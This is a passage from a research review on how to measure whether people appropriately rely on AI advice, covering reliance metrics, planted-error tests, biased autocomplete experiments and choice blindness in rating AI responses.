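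Trust questionnaires therefore predict behavior only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire scores correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed the AI's advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Lee and See describe a 1993 result in which scores on a scale of complacency about automation predicted the opposite of what one would expect. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on the scale caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

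Trust questionnaires have improved. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that McGrath and colleagues have validated a 12-item trust scale for current AI and developed a three-item version. Scores on both changed when the researchers made a system more or less trustworthy. The review still warns that a trust score alone can't establish good judgment. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) lists a newer scale that treats "suspension of critical judgment" as a component of trust, but like other surveys, this scale can detect only the suspensions that people have noticed.

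### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest behavioral measure is how often people's answers match the AI's. It overstates reliance, because people might have given many of the matching answers anyway. Most researchers therefore ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice, and then ask for a final answer.

For yes-or-no decisions, they can then calculate the switch fraction, which is the number of times a person switched to the AI's answer divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it (*Knowing About Knowing*, 2023). A doctor who disagrees with the AI about 20 scans and switches on 15 of them has a switch fraction of 75%.

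For numerical estimates, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a builder estimates that a job will take 40 days, the AI estimates 60, and the builder settles on 45. The builder has moved 5 of a possible 20 days toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 5/20, or 0.25. It would be 0 if the builder had stayed at 40 and 1 if the builder had adopted the AI's 60. If the builder's first estimate had been 60, the formula would require dividing by zero. Neither measure can assess reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start.

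*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when its source was described as poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. People respond to an adviser's reputation, but fairly weakly, and usually give more weight to their own estimate than to the advice.

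Averages can hide very different behavior. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) notes that an average weight of 0.3 on advice could come from someone who always moves 30% of the way toward it, or from someone who ignores it seven times out of ten and copies it the other three. In the paper's experiment, 89 people estimated the mix of blue and orange in a display, saw a machine's recommendation and answered again. The most common strategy was a simple average of the first estimate and the recommendation. A person who does this every time, whether the advice is excellent or absurd, is following a rule that takes no more thought than copying, even though the answers look carefully weighed.

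### Counting good switches and good refusals

None of these measures shows whether people switched in the right cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies by Raees and Papangelis (2026), describes two that do, both introduced by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person refused to switch when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Ten of the 22 studies used this approach.

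Suppose an insurer's AI decides 95 of 100 claims correctly, and a claims handler working alone gets 80 right. Their decisions differ on 23 claims, of which the AI is right on about 19 and the handler on about four. The handler's final score depends on which decision they choose for each of those 23.

| Handler's policy | Correct switches (of 19) | Correct refusals (of 4) | Claims right (of 100) |
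| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never switch | 0 | 4 | 80 |
| Always switch | 19 | 0 | 95 |
| Refuse five times at random | About 15 | About 1 | About 92 |
| Refuse five times after studying the claims | 17 | 3 | 96 |

Both handlers who refuse five times have a switch fraction of 78%, but the one who studies the claims gets about four more right. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) formally make the same distinction, separating how often people follow the AI when they disagree with it from "discrimination loss", what people lose by following it in the wrong cases.

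### Right 95% of the time

The handler who always switches would correctly say that the AI is right 95% of the time, so their trust is perfectly calibrated. But if the AI had told them to reject a claim that it actually told them to pay, they would have rejected it. Their judgment contributed nothing to any of the 100 decisions. Their trust would still be perfectly calibrated even if they had a large awareness gap and believed that they had decided half of the claims themselves.

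Calibration in this sense concerns the average, but anyone who is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes needs to know which five claims it got wrong. The handler is in the same position as Ben, the test taker who correctly expected to get six out of ten but did not know which six.

Lee and See saw that calibration isn't enough and wrote that trust should also have resolution and specificity. Resolution means that trust changes as the system's capability changes, and specificity means that it applies to particular functions and moments. A handler with more specific trust might accept the AI's view on broken windows and doubt it on water damage. This would help if the AI made most of its mistakes on water damage, but the handler could still approve every window claim unread and miss a bad one.

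People's decisions can improve without them getting better at spotting mistakes, as an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows. In it, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw one verdict based on the photos and another based on the specifications, written explanations, or all of these. People who saw only the overall verdict decided correctly 61.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for those who saw everything.

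People given the fullest display did better because they followed the AI more. They accepted 77.4% of its correct advice, compared with 67.8% for the plainest display, but rejected only 35.4% of its wrong advice, compared with 43.8%. The difference in rejections could be due to chance when all four displays are compared. But people who saw the separate verdicts rejected 35.8% of wrong advice, compared with 41.9% for everyone who didn't see them, and that difference was statistically significant. Mishra and colleagues counted every correct final decision as appropriate reliance, so reliance became more appropriate on their main measure even though people caught fewer errors.

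The separate verdicts were persuasive mainly when they agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right. But participants couldn't have known this, and in ordinary life two matching assessments are often a good sign.

Making people more wary doesn't necessarily make them more discerning either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people, with AI advice, answered logic questions and estimated numbers from images. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

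### When deferring is the best policy

One objection is that studying the claims may not be worth the hours of reading, since the handler who does so gets 96 right and the one who always switches gets 95. Mishra's participants would have scored higher, at 75%, if they had copied the AI every time. When they overruled it, they were right only about a third of the time.

Raees and Papangelis say that people who follow everything an accurate system suggests are merely complying with it, not relying on it appropriately. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues instead for judging the person's strategy, because nobody can know in advance which answers will be wrong. On this view, a person should defer whenever they expect the AI to do better than they would, even if it then makes a mistake. That seems right as advice for getting good results, but it doesn't mean that a person who defers has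 judged the case themselves.

Deferring to the AI is the best policy when it is more accurate than the person and the person can't pick out its mistakes well enough to improve on it. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overruling the AI on yes-or-no decisions helps only when the person is right more than half the times they do it. Guo and colleagues compare the best possible use of both opinions with always following the person or the AI, whichever is better on average. In the insurance example, a handler who always knew whom to believe would get 99 claims right, so deferring leads to at most four avoidable errors per 100 claims. If nothing in the files indicates which claims the AI got wrong, deferring leads to no avoidable errors.

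If paying a fraudulent claim costs ten times as much as investigating an honest one, the handler should sometimes investigate even when the AI is probably right to approve the claim. The case for deferring also depends on the 95% figure remaining true, and a handler who no longer reads claims may not notice if a software update reduces it to 80%. If the insurer employs the handler to check the AI, a handler who always defers is not doing that job, even if the results are good.

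A claims handler might test the AI on several hundred old claims, conclude that they can't improve on its decisions, and choose to defer to it. This handler has used judgment once, to assess the system, and knows that they aren't judging individual claims. A colleague who gradually stopped reading the files but still believes that they review every claim is offloading without noticing. The colleague would make the same decisions as the handler and could give the same answers on a trust questionnaire.

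Measuring how much a person improves the result doesn't solve this. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes an index of human contribution, tested only in simulations. It is the joint score minus the AI's own score, divided by the joint score. The handler who always switches gets zero, as they should. But the one who studied the claims gets (96 − 95)/96, or about 1%, despite thinking hard about all the disagreements. The index measures how much judgment added to accuracy, which can be very little even when a person uses their judgment constantly.

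### Asking for a first answer makes people think

In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. Researchers need that first answer to count how often people switch to the AI's answer or reject it, but asking for it changes what they are measuring. A handler who normally approves whatever the AI recommends now has to read the claim and form an opinion. As mentioned earlier, people who had to write down an answer before searching Google were less confident in their abilities than ordinary Google users.

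People may also hold on to an answer once they have given it. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes evidence that people stay too close to their first estimate and think less about the advice as a result. Order matters outside numerical tasks too. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people most when they came first, and people who had already read the reviews themselves often didn't change their opinion at all. Studies that ask for a first answer therefore probably understate how much people rely on AI when they see its output first. A hospital that tested its radiologists this way might overestimate how independent they are in normal work, where they see the AI's marks as soon as they open the scan.

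Mishra and colleagues could count how often people accepted wrong advice, but they didn't ask people to answer before seeing the advice, so they couldn't tell whether someone who agreed with the AI had copied it or reached the same conclusion alone. Randomly varying the advice, as in the experiments proposed earlier, avoids this problem without requiring a first answer.

Ambient AI usually makes its suggestion before the user has come up with an answer. When the Gmail user opens the aunt's message, the suggested reply about the cake is already there, so there is no first estimate to put into the weight-of-advice formula. Asking the user to write down a preferred dessert before the suggestion appears would make the feature a different product.

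*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that the standard measures fail for language models more generally. A conversation with a chatbot has no single moment of decision, and the user's ideas and the AI's soon become hard to separate. If a manager accepts the AI's argument for closing a branch office but keeps the office open, it is unclear whether the manager has relied on the AI. The paper suggests additional measures, such as how much users edit a draft and whether they open its sources.

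Many everyday tasks also have no right answer, but Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly studied appropriate reliance in tasks where the advice is either right or wrong. Researchers can't count correct switches and correct refusals when the question is whether to bring cake or pie. But a summary that leaves out the aunt's question about what time to arrive contains a mistake, and researchers can plant such mistakes to see whether anyone catches them.

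## Can planted errors show whether anyone is checking?

A planted error is a wrong AI output that someone inserts to see whether the user catches it. If a hospital's AI is usually right, a radiologist who studies every scan and one who copies the AI's marks will write nearly identical reports. But if a planted error marks healthy tissue as a tumor, their reports should differ. Planted errors show what people do while the AI is on, which a test without AI can't.

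Planted errors are better at showing that someone is checking than that nobody is. A radiologist who regularly catches subtle errors in an AI's marks without rejecting correct ones must be looking at the scans. But a radiologist who misses an error may have looked just as carefully.

### False threats in airport luggage

Airports have tested security staff this way for more than 20 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was about to introduce software that showed baggage screeners fictional guns and recorded their responses. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

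The software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the added image.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analyzed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners whose catch rate for fictional threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching a real prohibited item that an auditor tried to smuggle past them. So people's responses to planted errors can predict how they respond to real ones.

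Even a roughly reliable score required about 100 fictional threats per screener, and more once most screeners were catching over 90% of them. The images were also easier to spot than real threats. Buser and colleagues describe earlier research in which screeners judged about a third of the images at one airport unrealistic. Planted AI errors could also be easier to spot than real ones. An email summary that gets the sender's name wrong is easier to catch than one that leaves out a question, so a test with too many obvious errors would make users look more careful than they are.

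### An assistant that was right or wrong at random

Shaw and Nave based their idea of cognitive surrender on three planted-error experiments with 1,372 participants in total. They gave participants seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI could consult a chatbot about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random, with a short explanation.

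In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot, which they consulted on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Counting puzzles on which they didn't consult the chatbot, people who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They were also more confident on average than people working alone (77.0% versus 65.3%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

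The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, so some participants would have written "10 cents" without it. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence because the study randomized who had the chatbot and when it was wrong.

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every puzzle but one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People with the time limit who consulted the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was set to give correct answers and 12.1% when it was set to give wrong ones.

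The third experiment had 450 participants. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. But they solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% on the one puzzle they did without it. The payments and feedback came together, so the experiment can't show which helped. Feedback alone might have taught people that the chatbot was unreliable.

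### Telling right advice from wrong

The share of wrong answers that people reject can be misleading, because someone could reject answers at random. A simple way to correct for this is to compare how often people follow right and wrong advice:

discrimination score = follow rate for right advice − follow rate for wrong advice

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the score was 92.7 − 79.8, or 12.9 points. Someone who followed all the right advice and none of the wrong advice would score 100. Someone who followed all advice or rejected all of it would score 0, and someone who decided by tossing a coin would score about 0.

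| Shaw and Nave's participants | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

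Payment and feedback made people more discerning, not just more suspicious, because they also followed slightly more of the correct advice. The negative score under time pressure may be due to chance, since the difference between the two groups in that experiment was not statistically significant.

These scores cover only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the AI. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more consulted it more often and followed more of its wrong answers. People who rarely consulted it might have been more discerning if they had seen its advice.

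Ambient AI avoids this problem because everyone sees its suggestions. In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a tool that suggests a line of code whenever the user pauses. The tool occasionally showed 55 programming students a line that didn't fit their task, such as one that counted down when they needed to count up. Students who more often pressed Tab to accept suggestions also accepted more of the planted errors (a correlation of 0.73). But much of this correlation is automatic, since anyone who accepts every suggestion will accept the planted ones too. Comparing how often each student accepted ordinary and planted suggestions would better show who was reading them.

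*EduPanel* (2026) reports both figures needed for a similar score. Experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, a difference of 34 percentage points. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. They often recognized that the AI's ratings were wrong but rarely changed their own, so a test based only on final ratings would have missed much of their checking.

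### From missed errors to an awareness gap

People can copy answers knowingly, so a low discrimination score alone doesn't show an awareness gap. Researchers also have to ask people what share of the AI's errors they think they would catch.

Suppose a user says they would catch 70% of the errors but catches 20%, a gap of 50 percentage points. It is better to also ask what share of right answers they would reject, because some of their catches may be lucky. If they expect to reject 5% of right answers, their predicted discrimination score is 65 (70 − 5). If their measured score is 12.9, the gap is about 52 points. Asking for these estimates might put people on guard, so researchers should ask after the test but before revealing which answers were wrong.

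Shaw and Nave didn't ask people how many errors they thought they had caught. Many would probably have overestimated the number, because in the third experiment people were about as confident in their answers when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans, many of whom reported checking AI output, for instance by comparing it with other online sources. A survey can't show how many mistakes those checks catch.

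In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared people's confidence with their success at catching errors. They had 36 people complete six programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code passed the automated tests but had a hidden defect. For example, a billing program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

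In 65 of the 71 cases, these participants did more than run the required tests. But many only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work, which wouldn't necessarily reveal the billing defect. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize what it meant. Someone can therefore check, truthfully say so, and still miss a planted error because they checked badly.

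Participants had some sense of how carefully they had looked. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. However, finding the defect may have made them feel thorough.

### When the AI is nearly always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and the AI model they used got almost all of them wrong.

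When no money was at stake, people without AI answered correctly 27.5% of the time, and people with AI 9.2%. The AI must therefore have led some people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have been right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

The last experiment is the most relevant to ambient AI, because the AI's answer appeared beside every question without anyone asking for it. With no money at stake, people declined to answer 35% of questions without AI but only 1% with it. The share they got right fell from 27% to 7%. People can evidently defer to an AI they never chose to consult. Other participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Those who saw the AI's answers got 14% right, still about half the share that people without AI got right.

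The researchers didn't ask participants how much of each answer was their own, so the study doesn't measure the awareness gap. It also can't provide a discrimination score, because the AI gave almost no right advice. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether people would be as ready to stop answering "I don't know" if the AI were usually right. They also tried the questions on three more advanced models, which were often right on all but the hardest question. Someone used to those models would have had good reason to expect a right answer.

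### What can five missed errors show about one person?

Suppose an insurer plants five errors in the AI recommendations that one claims handler sees, and the handler misses all of them. If the handler normally catches half of all errors, the chance of this is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/32, or about 3%

The handler therefore probably catches fewer than half. But five misses don't show that they never check.

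| Share of errors the handler normally catches | Chance of missing five in a row |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 0.03% |

Someone who catches one error in five would miss all five planted errors about a third of the time. If the insurer tested 200 handlers who each catch half of the errors, about six of them would miss all five through bad luck. It would be unfair to discipline them on that evidence.

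Five errors are more useful for testing what the handler believes about their own checking. If they had said beforehand that they catch 80% of errors, and this were true, the chance of missing all five would be about 1 in 3,000. So after five misses, the insurer could be fairly sure that the handler had an awareness gap, but wouldn't know how large it was.

This calculation assumes that the errors are equally hard and that missing one doesn't make missing the next more likely. Five misses on one afternoon when the handler is tired are much weaker evidence than five spread over a month. Difficulty also matters. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. If all five errors were as hard as the hardest task, about 66% of people would miss every one. The insurer could first show the errors to handlers who know something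 is wrong. If they can't find an error either, missing it is no sign of inattention.

Measuring one person's catch rate to within about ten percentage points takes around 100 planted errors. If the insurer planted errors in 2.9% of claims, the rate at the European airport, the handler would have to process about 3,400 claims. Measuring a whole department is much easier, since 100 handlers would need only one planted error each.

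### Puzzles and low stakes

Professionals also follow wrong advice on tasks like those in their jobs, where people might be more careful than they are with trick puzzles. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI.

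The objection about low stakes is harder to dismiss. One programmer in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more on serious work. Payments of 10 or 20 cents improved people's answers in the experiments above, so the prospect of a lawsuit or an injured patient might help much more. But real work also has deadlines and seldom provides feedback after every decision.

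*A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomized trial with real AI errors, offers some encouraging evidence. It found that doctors overseeing the AI identified most hallucinations. Cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the AI's responses, but that figure leaves out any errors they missed. Planted errors avoid this problem because researchers know where they are.

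### When errors are rare

The AI in most of these experiments was wrong far more often than current models are on similar tasks. The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments was wrong about half the time, and the AI suggestions given to radiologists were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases. People who defer to a model that is right 99% of the time are much less likely to be misled.

Failing to catch an AI's errors also does less damage when the model is better. If an AI is wrong on half of 1,000 cases and its user catches 20% of the errors, 400 errors get through. If it is wrong on ten cases and the user catches none, only ten get through.

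But people are probably less likely to catch an error when errors are rare. Buser and colleagues cite several studies in which people were less likely to find targets that seldom appeared. This is one reason airports give screeners fictional threats to find. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong may therefore overestimate how many rare errors people would catch in everyday use.

Dissanayake and colleagues found hints that one success can be enough to make some people less vigilant after a failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when they had done a task with correct code between the failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from just six people. The defects also differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

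Planted errors can change the behavior they are meant to measure. If a company's AI is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and the company plants errors in 3% of them, its employees will see about 30 times as many errors as before. They may start reading more carefully, which is good for the company, but the test would then overestimate how carefully they read before it began. Researchers could test for this effect by randomly assigning some employees to see a planted error in every 20 outputs and others in every 500. If the second group catches a smaller share, people who see no planted errors probably catch an even smaller share.

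Like the standard measures of reliance, planted errors only work on tasks with a right answer. A manager's choice between two good job candidates has no right answer, so researchers would have to secretly swap the choice and see whether the manager notices.

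## Can people tell which choices and opinions were their own?

When a question has no right answer, researchers can slant an AI's suggestions and see whether people's opinions shift the same way, or secretly swap a person's choice for another and see whether they object. Most people in these experiments don't report being influenced or misled. But some notice and don't say so, and someone who misses a swap may still have thought hard about the original choice.

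### Autocomplete that takes a side

The experiments closest to ambient AI tested autocomplete, which many people already have in their email. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), 2,582 people wrote short essays on public issues, some with AI autocomplete suggestions that favored one side. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design.

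In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others had an AI autocomplete that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favor of testing, which they could accept by pressing Tab. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. People with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so writing with the suggestions must have shifted people's views beyond what the arguments alone did.

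About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its words, but opinions shifted in this group too. Counting accepted suggestions would miss this influence.

The second experiment recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, one writer began an answer with "In my view", and the AI continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Only people who wrote with the AI moved from their earlier opinions toward its position.

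The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others right afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. If the suggestions had worked only because people didn't realize they were slanted, the warning should have weakened their effect. People may have ignored the warning, but even those who took it seriously would have learned only that the AI was biased, not how much of their opinion came from it. To correct for the influence, they would have had to guess what they would have thought without the AI.

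The researchers deliberately biased the AI, so ordinary autocomplete may change people's opinions less. Participants used the biased AI for only one session, and nobody checked whether their new opinions lasted.

### Did people know that the AI had influenced them?

According to Science News, about three quarters of the people who received AI suggestions said they were "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the AI had influenced their thinking or arguments.

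In an earlier experiment with very similar questions, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest wrote with an AI that had hidden instructions to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. People whose AI favored social media were about twice as likely to argue in its favor as those who wrote alone. Afterwards, 45% of them said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. On average, people with AI still wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the AI.

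Jakesch and colleagues then measured awareness by asking people how far they agreed with two statements. When the AI's suggestions supported their view, 10% of people disagreed that the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", compared with 30% when the suggestions opposed their view. About 34% agreed that the assistant "inspired or changed my thinking and argument" when its suggestions supported their view, compared with about 20% when they didn't. People were therefore more likely to notice the slant when they disagreed with it, but less likely to think it had affected them.

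These questions are a rough measure. Someone can find an argument reasonable and still know it is one-sided. The second statement could cover anything from borrowing a phrase to changing sides.

Comparing a group's shift with what individuals say also may not show that anyone who denied being influenced was wrong. Out of every 100 people, about 35 would have said that social media is good without the AI, and 45 said so with it. Ten people changing their answers could produce that difference. Since about a quarter of the participants said the AI had affected them, everyone who denied it could in principle have been right. The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues could help settle this, because it recorded each person's earlier opinion. If people who denied any influence moved toward the AI's position as much as those who admitted it, many of the denials must have been wrong.

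The 2023 study suggests that some people lost track of their own opinions. At the end, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had thought about social media before the task. The researchers had assigned people to groups at random, so the groups should have given similar answers. But the AI had shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation, compared with about 20% for current opinions. Some people apparently remembered always leaning toward the AI's view, though they may also have wanted to seem consistent. If their memory of the old opinion shifted with the new one, they would have noticed little change.

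A writer who doesn't notice their opinion shifting may still have used judgment. They might have read the AI's argument, found it convincing and changed their mind for a good reason. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify how opinions shifted, and described three possibilities. People may consciously adjust their stated opinion to match what they wrote, infer their opinion from what they wrote, or have the AI's arguments fresh in their minds. Those who consciously adjusted their answers would presumably know it.

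### Defending a choice one never made

Choice blindness is failing to report that someone has secretly replaced one's choice, often while giving reasons for the replacement. Johansson, Hall and colleagues first reported it in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials used a magician's trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People reported the swap 13% of the time. On most of the other swapped trials, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

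Later experiments found similar effects with the taste of jam, the smell of tea, and moral and political opinions. People caught more of the swaps involving moral opinions, between a third and a half, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026). In some experiments, people went on to prefer the face they wrongly believed they had chosen.

Wu applied the method to people comparing AI responses. Companies use such comparisons to train their models, and the comparisons also serve as a form of human oversight. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better response from 20 pairs. On half of the trials, they then saw a new page with one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain their choice. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected.

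Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a response that wrongly said Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it for being "specific and accurate".

Wu had AI models sort the written explanations by which response they matched, and then checked the sorting by hand.

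| Type | What the explanation referred to | Share of 200 swaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detected | The swap itself | 9% |
| Accepted | The response on the page, which the person had rejected | 21% |
| Recalled | The response the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Generic | Neither, for example "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

The 91% figure therefore combines very different kinds of behavior. Only the accepted explanations, about a fifth of the total, clearly gave reasons for a response the person had rejected. The generic explanations would fit either response, so the true share that gave reasons for a rejected response could be as high as 56.5%.

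Wu interprets the recalled explanations as a sign of implicit memory, meaning that people remembered their choice without consciously spotting the swap. A simpler possibility is that, having just read two responses and picked one, some people typed their reasons without reading the next page. They would then miss the swap but could still know exactly what they had chosen and why.

Many of the original choices may also have reflected weak preferences. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for random choices. If both responses seem equally poor, people have little reason to remember which one they picked.

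### Noticing and saying nothing

Researchers running choice blindness experiments usually assume that people who don't mention a swap didn't notice it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested that assumption with 64 people at the University of Tübingen. In one experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two color photographs, and in another, 23 people chose the more attractive of two faces. A computer then showed one picture for five seconds while a camera measured the person's pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Eight times per person, the computer showed the picture they had rejected. Participants then explained their choice aloud. At the end, the researchers revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet of all the pairs.

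| | Color photographs | Faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps identified later | 83% | 29% |
| Other pairs wrongly identified as swaps | 3% | 9% |

People's pupils widened more for swapped pictures than for unswapped ones, and by a similar amount whether or not they reported the swap. All 41 people in the photograph experiment later said they had noticed swaps, including ten who had never mentioned one. Most of those who had reported only some swaps said they thought they had pressed the wrong key. Of the ten who had reported none, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen. So even a detailed explanation for choosing the wrong picture doesn't show that the person missed the swap.

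The evidence is strong for photographs and weaker for faces, which the original experiment used. In the memory test, people picked out only 29% of the face swaps they hadn't reported. But they also failed to pick out nearly half of the swaps they had reported, so the test probably didn't detect many swaps that people had noticed.

People may have identified some swaps only by inference, after learning about the trick. They could look at a pair, work out which picture they would have chosen and remember having explained the other one. Wider pupils don't prove that people consciously noticed a swap either. In the face experiment, people's pupils widened even for swaps they neither reported nor identified later. They may have noticed those swaps and forgotten them, or their bodies may have reacted without conscious awareness.

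The Tübingen participants also had more chances to become suspicious, because half of the pictures they had to explain were swaps. In the photograph experiment, only 10 of the 41 people reported the first swap, although 31 identified it later.

These results could greatly change how we should interpret Wu's 91%. If Wu's participants silently noticed 29% of the swaps they didn't report, about 64% of all the swaps went unnoticed, but if they silently noticed 83%, only about 15% of all the swaps went unnoticed. The tasks were too different to say which figure is closer. In Wu's questionnaire, nine people who had never objected to a swap could describe the trick afterwards, which is some evidence of silent noticing.

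Wu argues that an annotator's reason for letting the wrong answer on the screen stand makes no difference to the data. A company that collects ratings stores only the answer, so it gets the same bad data whether the annotator was fooled, confused or too polite to complain.

That is right about the data, but it doesn't establish what the annotator believed. Someone who knows that the displayed choice isn't theirs has no awareness gap, even if they invent reasons for it. The remedy would also differ, because an annotator who notices and says nothing may only need a button for reporting mistakes, while one who doesn't notice would never press it.

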